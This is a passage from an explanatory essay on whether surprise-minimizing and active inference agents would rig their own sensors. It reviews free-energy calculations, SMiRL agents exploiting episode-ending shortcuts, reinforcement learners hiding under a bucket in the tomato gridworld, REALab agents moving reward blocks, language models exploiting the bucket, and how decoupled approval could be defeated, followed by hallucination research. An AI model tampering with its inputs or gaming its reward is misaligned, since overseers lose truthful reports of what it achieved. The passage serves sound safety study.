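So far the agent has had to choose between heating the room and rigging the sensor. If it could do both, the room would be warm with probability 0.9 and the sensor would always read "warm".

An agent with preferences over room states would then score 0.021 for heating the room and rigging the sensor, against 0.346 for heating alone. It would warm the room and make its own sensor uninformative, even though its preferences were about the room and its model correctly represented the tampering. With preferences over inputs and the later signal, doing both scores 0.072, against 0.456 for heating alone. Both changes give the agent a reason to heat the room, but neither gives it a reason to leave a noisy sensor alone.

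The agent can have a reason to leave the sensor alone if its designer thinks to add a preference for an intact sensor. Suppose the agent prefers an intact sensor with probability 0.9, independently of its preference for a warm room. Heating the room now scores 0.451, while heating the room and rigging the sensor scores 2.323. Lower scores are better, so the agent only heats the room. In this example, any preference for an intact sensor above about 58 percent is enough to produce that result.

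A longer plan could provide another reason to keep a working sensor, since the agent could use it to notice that the heating had failed and try again. The calculation leaves this out because the agent acts only once. Whether this benefit outweighs the sensor's ambiguity would depend on how often the heating fails and on the downsides of trying again.

### Where expected free energy comes from

In two of these comparisons, the result depended on information gain or ambiguity, so it matters whether a surprise-minimizing agent's objective must include those terms. The usual argument for including them is that an agent that minimizes free energy now should also expect to do so in the future and, because it doesn't know the future, must minimize expected free energy.

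Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the last step. They argue that a free energy for the future should, like ordinary free energy, measure the divergence between a belief about hidden states and the generative model, and be an upper bound on surprisal. They derive such a quantity, the *free energy of the future*, and find that it contains information gain with the opposite sign from expected free energy. An agent that minimizes it tries to get what it prefers while exploring as little as possible.

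Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the reward for learning is there "by construction" and doesn't follow from free energy minimization, though they don't deny that it is useful. They also propose a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*, which measures the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it desires. The replacement keeps the information gain and subtracts the ambiguity.

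Applied to the example with preferences over inputs, and assuming exact inference, the three quantities give these scores:

| Quantity the agent minimizes | Heating, 90% sensor | Heating, perfect sensor | Rigging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 0.435 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| Free energy of the future | 0.581 | 0.346 | 0.051 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.051 |

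With the free energy of the future, the agent prefers a rigged sensor even to a perfect one, because the score reduces to the average surprisal of the reading. With the replacement objective, the noisy sensor is no longer penalized for its ambiguity, but the agent still prefers rigging to it by a smaller margin. The dispute over the theory's foundations therefore affects whether the agent rigs a perfect sensor, but not whether it rigs a noisy one.

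Defenders of expected free energy have tried to derive it in other ways. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) presents it as an upper bound on surprisal while a system settles into its steady state. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues start from the physics of an agent that responds deterministically to its environment, and derive a score equal to risk over external states plus ambiguity. In their derivation, the form with preferred inputs and information gain is only a lower bound on this score.

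Champion and colleagues likewise find a published justification for the form with state preferences but none for the form with input preferences. If they are right, simple rigging loses in the better-justified version of the theory. That version still includes an ambiguity term, however, so the agent still has an incentive to jam the sensor as well as heat the room.

The newest derivation also keeps that incentive. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) recovers expected free energy from ordinary free energy by adding *epistemic priors* to the agent's model, which are extra factors that make informative plans more probable in advance. One factor weights each state by *e* raised to minus the entropy of the readings it produces, so a state with a stuck sensor would get 1.38 times the weight of a state with the 90 percent sensor.

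Nuijten and colleagues show that planning can use the same kind of inference as perception. In their experiments, which include a maze where a cue reveals the location of a reward, agents with the added priors seek information. But they choose those priors to produce the terms of expected free energy, so Millidge and colleagues' complaint still largely applies. A designer can build an agent that values information this way, but it doesn't follow that every surprise minimizer must value it.

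*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the construction to agents that are still learning how their world works. Such agents get a further reward, called *novelty*, for observations that improve their model's parameters. An agent that didn't know what rigging a sensor would do could therefore have a reason to try it. This reward would fade as the agent learned the effects of rigging, but the low ambiguity of a stuck sensor would last.

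### Preferences in published models

Published active inference models define preferences over either observations or states. Millidge and colleagues describe an agent's goals as a desired distribution over observations, but note that some newer work puts the preferences on states. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. Da Costa and colleagues (2020) start from preferred states and recommend preferences over outcomes mainly when the agent doesn't yet know its model or is still learning which states exist. Nuijten and colleagues also define preferences over states.

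Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how the choice of preferences affects an agent. They also report that researchers who put active inference agents into environments designed for reinforcement learning commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent desires. Such an agent has preferences over an input, as in the first calculation, so the wireheading argument applies to it almost unchanged. If it could keep the signal high all the time, it would get the input it prefers with no ambiguity.

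Torresan and his colleagues test how narrowly an agent's preferences should focus on one goal. A *hard* preference puts nearly all its probability on a single state, and a *soft* one spreads it out. Their agents cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and some also receive an intermediate goal for each step. With hard preferences and intermediate goals, all ten agents reached the opposite corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents without intermediate goals failed more often but learned more about how their actions moved them around the grid.

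These agents couldn't have tampered, because they observe their position directly and have no action that affects the observation. But hard preferences worked best when the agents also had intermediate goals, and a designer might reasonably use them in a system with a real sensor. If those preferences were about the sensor's readings, they would make rigging more attractive, as the change from 0.95 to 0.99 did in the example with the perfect sensor.

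No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an active inference agent would rig its own sensor if it could. The nearest recent work, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), studies reinforcement learners rewarded for keeping internal needs satisfied. They can take a "tamper action" that earns this reward without advancing the task. These agents have something like a surprise minimizer's fixed expectations, but they learn from reward instead of comparing policies by expected free energy.

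## What simulated and trained agents do when they can alter their inputs

Researchers have trained agents to minimize surprise, but those agents had no way to alter their sensors. The trained agents that could falsify their own inputs were learning from reward.

### Agents rewarded for familiar sights

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward came from seeing things like those they had already seen. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state *s* and receives the reward

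$$r_t=\ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where *p* is a simple statistical model, with parameters θ, of everything the agent has observed since the episode began. The reward is therefore the surprisal with its sign reversed. The agent then adds the new state to its record, refits the model and acts again, while a standard learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward.

This agent normally starts without prior preferences and comes to expect whatever it keeps seeing, much like Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker. It also observes the parameters of its own model, so it can learn to act now in ways that make later states more familiar.

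The SMiRL agent played Tetris on a board four squares wide and ten high. Its model recorded how often each square had held a block. If a square has been full 5 percent of the time, finding a block there has a surprisal of 3.00 nats and finding it empty has 0.05, for an average of 0.20. A square that is full half the time averages 0.69. An agent that keeps most of the board empty by clearing rows therefore has lower average surprisal. After 3,000 training epochs, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched an agent trained directly to avoid losing.

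Two scenarios used the video game Doom, in which enemies throw fireballs at the player. Explosions are an unusual sight, and the agent learned to dodge the fireballs. In other tasks, the agent controlled a simulated two-legged robot and observed its joint angles and limb velocities. When the robot started out sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground. On a treadmill moving backwards at one metre per second, it learned to jump forward, and on a narrow pedestal it kept its balance while boxes flew at it. Surprise minimization alone didn't produce a good walking gait, but the robot's gait on the treadmill improved when Berseth and colleagues added a reward for novelty.

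### Why the world had to be unstable

In a static game, an agent can keep its input familiar by doing nothing, as critics of the free-energy principle would expect. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose environments where disruptive events happen even when the agent does nothing. In their example, a robot standing outdoors is exposed to every kind of weather. Building a shelter puts it in unfamiliar states at first, but its observations are steadier once it is inside.

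Instability was measured by comparing the estimated entropy of the states visited under three ways of playing: SMiRL, random actions, and a novelty seeker rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Game | Novelty seeker's entropy minus random play's | SMiRL's entropy minus random play's |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Take Cover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 |
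| River Raid (Atari) | −5.5 | +5.8 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In Defend the Line, the enemies already supplied so much variety that the novelty seeker could add none, while SMiRL removed a great deal. In Berzerk, the novelty seeker had to create variety, and SMiRL found little to remove. SMiRL failed at its own objective in River Raid, where its states were more varied than those of random play. (The scale depends on how each game represents its states, so only comparisons within a row mean much.)

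Another task tests whether a surprise minimizer will accept surprise now to avoid more later, as Seth, Millidge and colleagues argued it would in reply to the dark-room problem. The agent starts in a haunted house among moving enemies. A safe room lies beyond doors that change position in every episode, so searching for them exposes the agent to unfamiliar input. With SMiRL's reward alone, the agent never found the room because it explored too little. With an extra reward for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, and its surprisal was higher early in the episode but much lower once it was safe. The experiment supports the claim that long-term surprise minimization can favour searching, but not the claim that it produces enough curiosity by itself.

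### Shortcuts to familiar input

In an appendix, Berseth and colleagues describe loopholes that some of their agents exploited before the researchers closed them. In Doom, agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because every new episode began in a similar state. The researchers had to switch on "god mode", a setting that stops the player from dying. In Tetris, agents could keep their boards similar by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower until the game ended. The researchers changed the game so that a failure emptied the board but didn't end the episode or the agent's record of it.

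Ending the episode by losing is closer to retreating to a dark room than to sensory tampering, because the agents really did lose and their input accurately reflected it. Still, the shortcuts show that an agent trained on surprisal can reach familiar input in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, and the good play in Doom and Tetris depended on blocking them. The robot results were more robust. When episodes had a fixed length, so that a fall no longer ended them, the robot still fell less often on the cliff and the pedestal, although the learning algorithm had difficulty with the treadmill.

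None of these tasks gave the agent an action that changed its sensors, so tampering was impossible. The fact that the agents cleared rows and dodged fireballs is therefore no evidence that they would leave a sensor alone if they could alter it.

Their reward gives some reason to expect the opposite. If the Tetris agent could freeze its picture of the board from the start, every square would match its record exactly and the reward would stay at zero, its maximum. No real game could keep it there, because pieces keep falling. SMiRL also scores each state by the expectations the agent will have by then, the same scoring that made a fixed thermometer so rewarding.

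Berseth and colleagues suggest that adding surprise minimization to an ordinary reward might discourage an agent from exploiting mistakes in that reward, since exploits tend to be unusual behaviour. This could make an agent slower to try tampering, but it would be weak protection against tampering that lasts, because a rigged sensor is unfamiliar only at first. The agent in the haunted house learned to tolerate unfamiliar input on its way to a quiet room.

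*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds SMiRL's reward, with a weight of 0.12, to the main reward in a simulation of energy use. The combination made energy use steadier than the main reward did alone. This is useful if the agent steadies the energy use itself, but readings from a meter stuck at one value would look just as steady.

Robots that run on active inference have the same limitation as Buckley and colleagues' simulated agent. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule in which a motor command affects free energy only through the sensor reading it produces. A command that directly shifted the readings of a robot arm's joint sensors would therefore reduce free energy just as effectively as reaching for the target.

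### Curiosity and noise

Novelty seekers have the opposite weakness. The standard illustration is a *noisy television*. An agent that earns reward for input it failed to predict would keep watching a screen of random static, as the entropy seeker kept watching the random dots, whereas a surprise minimizer would have a reason to switch the television off. If the novelty seeker also has a remote control that picks channels at random, it can produce its own surprises and need never explore anything else.

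The novelty-seeking agents that Berseth and colleagues used for comparison behaved somewhat like this. In Tetris, they built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell as training went on. In Atari games, the novelty seeker tended to raise entropy and set off many flashes on the screen. The flashes were a real part of the game, so this wasn't tampering either. But the agent did act on the world to make its input noisier, and an entropy seeker with a delusion box could do that more directly.

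Berseth and colleagues note that methods which reward progress in learning avoid the trouble with noisy distractions, as the repaired knowledge seeker does.

### Tomatoes under a bucket

The earliest evidence here on agents that could falsify what they saw comes from reward learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds designed to test for unsafe behaviour. In one of them, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out, and the agent earns reward for the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on a square that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, whatever the plant's real condition.

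The task grew out of a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord. Leike and colleagues kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for how many plants were actually watered. They note that Ring and Orseau had studied the same kind of problem with their delusion box.

If the agent's round of the garden takes 20 steps, each plant will look watered about 76 percent of the time. If the agent stays under the bucket instead, every plant will always look watered, but the plants will dry out. After 100 steps, the length of an episode, only about 5 percent of those watered at the start would still be watered.

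The researchers trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, so they earned a high visible reward but a poor hidden score.

These agents could act honestly or dishonestly, and they learned to prefer the dishonest action. But they had no model of the garden. They learned by trial and error that standing on one square brings a high reward, without representing the difference between a watered plant and one that merely looks watered. Leike and colleagues raise this point themselves, asking how the agent could know that the bucket square isn't an ingenious sprinkler that waters everything at once. The experiment therefore shows that training on a corruptible input can produce tampering, but it doesn't show that the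 agents understood the deception when they chose it.

A surprise minimizer's behavior in the same garden would depend on its expectations. If it always expects watered plants, it can water them or put on the bucket, and the bucket gives the steadier view. An agent like SMiRL, which comes to expect whatever it keeps seeing, could also stand still until every plant had dried up, after which its view would never change. The bucket would only give that agent a constant view sooner, so a small penalty for walking to it might make neglecting the plants the better choice. This fits the results in Doom and Tetris, where agents with flexible expectations found familiar input without falsifying their observations.

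### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem in a three-dimensional simulation. Ordinary simulations deliver reward through a channel the agent can't alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks represents the reward, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

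Kumar and colleagues describe three agents that were supposed to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The first agent learned from reward. It ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. The second copied a demonstrator's actions and left the blocks alone. The third chose each action for the immediate score a simulated adviser gave it. It gathered apples until its route brought it close to a block, which it then picked up.

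In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) measured how often agents tampered with their feedback. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
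| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of its own action (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own action (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

(Q-learning estimates how good each action is, while policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly.)

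The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent probably measures accidents, such as bumping into a block on the way to an apple. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from carelessness, so they recommend this kind of comparison instead. Against that baseline, 78 percent is a large effect, even though it varied by 20 percentage points across the three training runs. The other agents had only two runs each, so small differences between them are less reliable. Penalizing tampering flagged by a trained detector did not solve the problem.

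The approval learners planned only one step ahead, a form of myopia that Cohen and colleagues discuss as a possible safeguard. This greatly reduced tampering, but the learners still tampered when the blocks happened to be within reach.

The remedy that worked best was *decoupled approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose picking an apple deserves a score of 1 and moving a block deserves 0, but moving the block adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. An ordinary approval learner reads 1 after picking the apple and 10 after moving the block, so it learns to move the block. If the decoupled agent moves the block half the time, the extra 10 is equally likely to be added whichever action it asks about. On average it reads 6 when it asks about the apple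 and 5 when it asks about the block, so the apple still scores 1 higher.

This method works only when tampering shifts every answer by the same amount. An agent that could make the blocks show a high score only for moving them would defeat it. The approval in these experiments also came from a network trained on secure rewards, so they required an uncorrupted measure of success at the start.

A surprise minimizer can't use the remedy as it stands, because it has no supervisor to ask about actions it didn't take. It scores an action by the input that follows, so when it rigs that input, the result always counts in favour of rigging it. However, moving the blocks falsified only the reward and not the agent's view of the room, so it would not be enough for a surprise minimizer.

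### Whether agents find the opportunity

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had already discovered the delusion box. The tomato agents found the bucket by moving at random through a grid of at most 100 squares, and the REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps or more. In larger worlds, an agent may never come across a way to alter its inputs.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports experiments with programs that approximate AIXI and several knowledge seekers in small mazes. The agents could only move or stand still, and they observed which neighbouring squares were walls, so they had no means of tampering. They looked for squares that dispense reward. Because exact planning is impossible, the standard agents planned only six steps ahead and estimated the value of each action from 600 simulated futures.

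Two versions of the AIXI agent mostly stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20-by-20 maze, the agent explored much of the area but settled at a mediocre dispenser and never found a better one. Once it stopped exploring, it would get no more evidence that it was missing anything. An approximate AIXI could miss a delusion box in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues list other conditions that make tampering more or less likely. An agent that acts through broad instructions, such as commands to a lower-level controller, may need only one decision to start tampering that takes many small movements to carry out. Tampering is also harder to avoid when the task requires handling the feedback mechanism. A robot sorting boxes has fewer chances to influence its supervisor than an assistant that talks to the supervisor all day. These conditions apply to any agent that learns from its input,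 including a surprise minimizer.

### Language models in the tomato garden

The bucket and block experiments are from 2017 and 2020, and the networks in the tomato garden had only two hidden layers of 100 units each. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested much more capable systems, four language models, in text versions of the same grid worlds. They did not train the models on the tasks. The prompt gave each model the grid, its identity in the grid and the available moves, but nothing about the aim or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

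| Model | Visible reward for tomatoes | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

For three of the models, the plants looked better than they were, so these models spent time under the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's visible and actual scores were identical, which is consistent with never going there, and it kept the most plants watered. No model came near the maximum visible score of roughly 55, so even GPT-5-mini did not just go to the bucket and stay there.

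Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. A stronger conclusion is hard to support, because a model that doesn't know the plants matter can step onto the bucket square without meaning to deceive anyone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's very high score on another of their tasks, which tests whether a model will let itself be interrupted, was misleading because its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect.

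One experiment tested whether stating the aim would help, using a boat race in which a player can collect reward by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when it was told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. Unclear instructions therefore explain part of the failure in that task but not all of it. This result doesn't show how much they explain in the tomato garden, where a model would also have to understand that the bucket changes only the view.

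Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward in some of the grid worlds. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes made it worse. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, because a model that can already collect some reward one way keeps doing that and never tries the behaviour its designers wanted. Using larger models or encouraging exploration did not change the pattern.

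Reward hacking, where a system earns reward without doing what its designers intended, also occurs outside such test worlds. Çağatan and Zhao cite several accounts of it in advanced reasoning models, including a 2025 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. These models learned from reward, so the evidence applies to surprise minimizers only by analogy. Language models first learn to predict text, which amounts to minimizing its surprisal. But the text is fixed in advance, so the model cannot make its input easier to predict at that stage.

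## Laboratory experiments on hallucination

A person who hallucinates can receive accurate input, such as silence, and still hear a voice, whereas the agent under the bucket in the tomato garden has a false view because its input is false. Many researchers attribute such hallucinations to misweighted inference, the error the agent in the cold room made when it trusted its prior over a reliable thermometer. Healthy brains also discount the sensations their own movements produce, which is closer to tampering.

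### How an expectation becomes a percept

Suppose someone has learned that a light usually comes with a tone. On a loudness scale where 0 is silence, they expect 8 when the light comes on, and they report a tone if their estimate is above 5. This time there is no tone, and their ears register 0. If the prior and the sensory signal are both bell-shaped, Bayes' rule gives an estimate that is the average of the two, weighted by their precisions π:

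$$\hat{x}=\frac{\pi_{\text{prior}}\times 8+\pi_{\text{senses}}\times 0}{\pi_{\text{prior}}+\pi_{\text{senses}}}$$

The same silence leads to different percepts at different precisions:

| Weighting | Prior precision | Sensory precision | Estimated loudness | Belief that loudness is above 5 | Surprisal of the silence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 | 2 | Almost 0% | 25.1 |
| Prior too precise | 9 | 3 | 6 | 99.97% | 72.5 |
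| Senses too imprecise | 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 88% | 9.6 |

In the last two rows, the person hears a tone that isn't there. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* treats the two imbalances as complementary explanations of hallucinated voices, since either one lets the prior dominate. Both rows give the same estimate because it depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, which is 3 to 1 each time.

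The surprisal differs greatly, however. Someone with an overprecise prior was almost certain of a tone, so silence surprises them more than it surprises anyone else in the table. Only the person who discounts their ears finds the silence less surprising than usual. A hallucination caused by an overprecise prior is therefore probably not a trick for lowering surprisal. The sharper prior does lower surprisal when the tone arrives as expected, from 1.06 to 0.51 nats, but in this example it lowers surprisal on average only if the tone comes about 99 percent of the time.

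### Tones that nobody played

In the 1940s the psychologist Douglas Ellson induced hallucinations by repeatedly pairing a sound with a visual cue. *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) used a modern version of this method to compare people who hear voices with people who don't. On each trial, participants saw a checkerboard and listened for a tone in white noise. At first, the checkerboard usually came with a tone they could barely detect. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tones became fainter and then mostly disappeared. Reporting a tone when there was only noise counted as a *conditioned hallucination*.

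The 59 participants belonged to four groups. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, and 14 had a similar illness but heard none. Another 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosed illness, and the last 15 neither heard voices nor had a diagnosis. This design separates hearing voices from being ill, which a comparison of patients with healthy people can't do.

All four groups had conditioned hallucinations, but voice-hearers had more of them, whether or not they were ill (P = 0.00006). The groups differed only when the tone was absent or very faint, and they detected tones at threshold about equally often. Voice-hearers were also more confident that they had heard the absent tones, and people with more severe hallucinations in daily life reported more conditioned hallucinations.

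A participant could press "yes" without hearing anything, either by guessing or to please the experimenter. Brain scans give some reason to doubt that this explains the results. Regions that responded to real tones were more active when participants reported hearing a tone that wasn't played than when they correctly reported hearing none. Powers and colleagues also fitted a model that treats perceiving a tone and deciding how to respond as separate stages, and the groups differed only in the perceptual stage.

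One parameter of this model, ν, measures how much weight a person gives to prior belief relative to sensory evidence. At 1 the two count equally, and above 1 the prior counts for more. Voice-hearers had a higher ν than the others, again regardless of diagnosis. Psychosis was instead linked to being slower to recognize that the checkerboard was becoming a less reliable sign of a tone. So a strong expectation of hearing something may contribute to voices, while slowness to notice change may be a feature of psychosis more broadly, including delusions.

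Because ν is a relative weight, a high value could mean that the prior is too precise or that the senses are too imprecise, the cases in the last two rows of the table. To separate these explanations, Duhamel, Mihali and Horga (2023), in *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases*, had 40 people from the general population judge intervals of time. Those more prone to hallucination showed only a limited kind of bias towards prior expectations.

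A much larger study suggests that the link between everyday hallucinations and ν is real but small. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered online version with 447 people, none of whom reported a clinical diagnosis. People more prone to hallucination had more conditioned hallucinations, were more confident in them, and relied more on their priors. People one standard deviation higher in proneness had, on average, a prior weighting about an eighth of a standard deviation higher. With an effect that small, someone's prior weighting in this task is a poor guide to whether they hallucinate.

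Martin and colleagues paired the tone with pictures of spiders for half the participants and flowers for the rest, to test whether threat makes expectations harder to unlearn. Spiders didn't change the overall rate of conditioned hallucinations. Among people who saw spiders, those with a stronger fear of them seemed to have more conditioned hallucinations early on and fewer later, when spiders no longer reliably came with a tone. They apparently learned and unlearned the association faster. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test, but it doesn't fit the idea that frightening associations automatically produce rigid priors.

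### When relying on prior knowledge helps

An expectation that makes people hear tones that weren't played in one task can improve perception in another. In *Shift toward prior knowledge confers a perceptual advantage in early psychosis*, Teufel and colleagues (2015) used photographs reduced to black and white blotches. Participants judged whether each image contained a person, which was very difficult at first. They then saw full-colour photographs, including the originals of the blotchy images, and repeated the test.

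According to the University of Cambridge, 18 people with very early signs of psychosis gained more from the photographs than 16 healthy volunteers did. Among another 40 healthy people, those who scored higher on tests of psychosis-proneness also gained more. The patients were not taking medication, so drugs can't explain their greater reliance on what they had learned.

Relying on prior knowledge made the patients more accurate here because the knowledge was true. The same habit would mislead them if they expected a voice in a silent room.

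The source of an expectation may also matter. Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, first asked 92 healthy people to tell distorted words from sounds that had a similar spectrum but contained no intelligible speech. Those with more unusual perceptual experiences were worse at this and more inclined to report a word. Proneness to delusions showed no such relationship.

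A second experiment, with 100 people, compared expectations based on participants' own guesses with expectations supplied by the experimenter. Both kinds were right half the time, so neither deserved more trust. In hallucination-prone people, participants' own guesses had more influence when the guesses were wrong, and the experimenter's suggestions had less influence when the suggestions were right. A general increase in the weight of all priors can't explain this. The results fit better with hallucination-prone people overrating the reliability of their own predictions.

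The participants had nothing to gain by confirming their guesses, and they couldn't alter the recordings, although the result may sound like a brain protecting its own hypotheses, as the "crooked scientist" charge claims.

### Dopamine and false tones in mice

The human studies mostly report correlations, so they can't show that overweighting priors causes hallucinations. In mice, researchers can change brain activity directly and observe the effect. In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice* (2021), Schmack, Bosc and colleagues gave mice and people almost the same task. Half the trials contained a tone hidden in noise, and the rest only noise.

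People pressed a button to report whether they heard a tone and moved a slider to show how confident they were. Mice poked their noses into one of two ports and then waited for a reward. The longer a mouse waited before giving up, the more confident the researchers took it to be. The researchers defined a *hallucination-like percept* as a confident report of a tone that wasn't there. Vice's *Scientists created a video game that makes people hear sounds* reports a sample of 220 people and dozens of mice. People who had more of these percepts in the task also reported more spontaneous hallucinations in daily life, though none had a psychiatric diagnosis.

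Mice made confident false reports more often after a dose of ketamine, which can cause hallucinations in people, and also when the researchers played the tone in more trials. Sensible inference would produce the second effect. If a mouse hears a sound that is equally likely with or without a tone in the noise, it should judge a tone 50 percent likely when half the trials have one, and 80 percent likely when 80 percent do. A mouse that uses accurate background knowledge in this way will still make some false reports.

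*How dopamine leads to hallucinations* (Bownds, 2021) reprints the researchers' summary of their findings. They measured dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and found that higher levels before a trial predicted a hallucination-like percept. Dopamine rose and fell with the mouse's expectation of reward in one part of the striatum, while in another part, the tail, it resembled an expectation of hearing the tone. When the researchers used light to raise dopamine in the tail, the mice had more hallucination-like percepts. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, reversed the effect.

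This mouse study is the strongest evidence that changing the brain's chemistry can cause confident false perception. Adam Kepecs, its senior author, said that more baseline dopamine seems to make an animal rely more on its prior beliefs (Bhandari, 2021, *Mice with hallucination-like behaviors reveal insight into psychotic illness*). But the researchers couldn't ask the mice what they heard, and a confident report is only an indirect sign that a mouse perceived a sound.

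The researchers also controlled the light, so the mice could not choose whether their perception changed. The rats in Olds and Milner's experiment, by contrast, switched on the current themselves. A mouse with a lever for the light could alter its own perception, but experimenters would have to rule out that it pressed the lever just because dopamine is rewarding.

### Evidence for weak priors

Other findings suggest that people with psychosis rely too little on their priors. Most people who look at the inside of a mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them, because they expect faces to be convex. People with schizophrenia are less susceptible to this illusion, as though that expectation influenced them less.

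*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes evidence for both views and explains how weak priors could produce voices. People normally predict their own inner speech, which reduces the brain's response to it. If the prediction is too weak, inner speech could stand out as though someone else were speaking. On this account, the person has too much confidence in a signal from inside the brain. The strong-prior account instead attributes the voices to too little confidence in the sensory evidence that no one is speaking.

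Results differ even among recent studies of similar people. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* (2024) found mostly normal inference in medicated people with schizophrenia who were past the acute phase. It also notes that earlier comparisons with healthy people had found that patients gave priors too much weight in some cases and too little in others. In contrast, *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* (2026) found that, among more than 800 adolescents and young adults, those at high risk of psychosis were more likely to report faces and speech in degraded images and sounds. Strong priors for faces and voices could explain this, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

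Some of the disagreement may come from treating "the prior" as one thing. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* (2020) found that the strength of people's perceptual priors correlated only weakly (0.24) with the strength of their more abstract, cognitive priors. Someone could have weak expectations about shapes but strong ones about what people are saying. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task-Dependent Signatures* (2026) also reports that the differences linked to psychosis proneness depend on the task.

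"Strong prior" can also mean different things in a model. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025) tested a version in which a strong prior means learning slowly from new evidence, but it didn't meet the researchers' criteria for a promising explanation. But people who hallucinate report more tones even in tasks where tones occur on exactly half the trials throughout, so they may start out expecting to hear something. If they learned at a normal rate, that expectation should fade during the task, and the data don't show it fading.

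The experiments therefore support the claim that prior expectations can override accurate input in some people and some tasks, but they don't establish that overweighted priors cause hallucinations in general. Either way, the weighting applies to input that has already arrived, and nobody in these studies chose a weighting for the experience it would produce.

### Discounting the evidence of one's own movements

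According to active inference, a person raises an arm by predicting that the arm is already rising. Sensors in the muscles and joints signal that it isn't moving. If the brain gives those signals too much weight, or precision, it will correct the prediction and the arm will stay where it is. To move the arm, the brain has to briefly reduce their precision so that the prediction lasts long enough for reflexes to carry it out. Researchers call this reduced response to self-produced sensation *sensory attenuation*.

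Suppose someone predicts that their arm is at 30 degrees while it hangs at 0. If the sensory signals have nine times the precision of the prediction, the brain's estimate is 3 degrees and the arm barely moves. If the ratio is reversed, the estimate is 27 degrees and the reflexes have a large mismatch to correct. Sensory attenuation must be partial, because reflexes with no sensory input would have no mismatch to correct.

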